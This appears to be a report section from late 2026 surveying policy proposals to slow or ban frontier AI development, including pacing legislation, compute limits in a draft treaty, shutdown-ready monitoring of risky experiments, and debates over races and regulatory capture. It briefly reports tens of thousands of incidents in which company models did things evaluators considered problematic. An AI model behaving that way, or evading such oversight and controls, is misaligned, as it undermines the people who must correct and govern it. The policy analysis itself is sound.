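The heads of the companies went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. An endorsement doesn't oblige a company to do anything. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White).

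Chan and colleagues published the most detailed list of measures later that month. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI helps make high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors to work inside the companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a voluntary version of this, but Anthropic could redact the findings and withdraw from part of the work, options that a legal requirement could remove.

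Reporting could also cover incidents. Olson (2026) writes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, but reporting them could give regulators early warning.

Chan and colleagues also propose ways to control an intelligence explosion directly. Governments could set safety requirements for continuing development, limit how fast capabilities grow, and require companies to do AI research on computers not connected to the internet. They could monitor the riskiest experiments and prepare to shut them down. Countries would share information about incidents and develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement before they needed one.

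The rest of the list concerns society at large. It includes making sure that AI obeys the law, giving citizens and branches of government the means to detect and challenge its misuse, and planning for emergencies such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

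In November Amodei turned his call into a plan for US legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

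Burtsev's model gives a rough idea of how much the wait could slow self-improvement. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of one month between an improvement and its effect on research, the effect could double in less than two months. Adding 90 days would lengthen the delay to four months and the doubling time to at least 6.8 months. But a company might avoid the wait by introducing many slightly stronger models, or by improving the harness around an old one. The rule would work only if regulators could measure small differences in capability, which current benchmarks measure badly.

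Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports two other parts of the plan, which would still let states pass stricter laws in most areas and let companies be held liable for harm even if they complied with the legislation. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic says it competes to set an example of safety, and Mowshowitz replies that by competing it also encourages others to race to superintelligence.

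On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement between governments, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these measures would limit the speed of AI progress, though disclosure and independent checks would make a limit easier to enforce.

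### A ban on superintelligence

Others want to stop the race. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute that Yudkowsky founded, describes how a ban could work and includes a draft treaty that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that could later admit other powerful states, so most of humanity would have little say in when the ban ended.

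The treaty would limit a training run to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any run above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so companies already train above the limit. They could keep using existing models.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ does now. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence. Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on computing power, because a few people can work on an algorithm in private.

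Enforcement would depend mainly on chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues think the treaty they drafted would have worked if governments had adopted it at the time, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some risk of authoritarian rule. They consider these harms better than even a 10% chance of extinction.

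| Proposal | Who decides | When it would apply | How binding | Can people revise it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government and its partners | Once they have the tools | Not binding | Not specified | Open letter |
| Measures of Chan and colleagues | Governments | Before and during an explosion | Binding if they become law | Yes, by changing the law | Recommendations |
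| Amodei's plan | US Congress and regulators | Before and during the training of frontier models | Binding on US developers | Yes, and states could go further | Proposal for legislation |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Binding, with inspections | Yes, by the executive council | Draft without government backing |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | From 2027 at the earliest | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | British goal for its G20 presidency |

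### Rivals, regulatory capture and delayed benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. Whatever its rivals do, each company gains by continuing, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

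Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports bills to tighten chip controls. A treaty with China would instead treat it as a partner. Chip controls might give China a reason to negotiate, or they might convince it that America wants to stay ahead rather than make AI safe. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) suggests that slowing the race may be impossible, and looks instead for a form of oversight that does not need the industry's permission.

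Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies can afford audits more easily than new ones, and a shared speed limit could preserve the leaders' positions. But Amodei would keep companies liable for harm and let states pass stricter laws, which a company seeking lenient rules would not want. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models. The companies' motives matter less if somebody else writes and enforces good rules.

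Delaying superintelligence could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more people now alive than it let die, provided it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept an even smaller reduction.

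This calculation favours a delay only if the delay makes AI safer, so it does not support one that careful developers observe and reckless ones ignore. Some measures make sense even for people who doubt the danger. A post on the blog Noahpinion recommends "low-regret" preparations, whose downsides would be small if the risk turned out to be exaggerated. Developing ways to verify an agreement would probably qualify, but a long ban would not.

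### What a delay is for

A delay is useful only if people use the time well. Suppose every company stopped training new models for two years while the number of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year. The companies would resume with about eleven times as much computing power, so AI might improve faster than before. If safety research had made no progress and nobody had agreed on any rules, the same companies would make the same decisions with less time to correct mistakes.

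Different tasks also need delays of different lengths. Sixty to ninety days may be enough to test a model, but not for a country to decide who should control it. In November 2016, a citizens' assembly in Ireland, whose members were chosen at random, began to discuss abortion. The country voted on it 18 months later. This was a single question in a small democracy, and people had already argued about it for decades. If AI advanced at ten times its recent pace, it would make 15 years of progress in those 18 months.

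Countries could start such discussions now, while delay is still only a proposal. They could decide in advance who could end a pause and what evidence they would need to do so. The draft treaty leaves these decisions to a council that starts with two governments. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires public support, but does not specify how to measure it or whose support would count.
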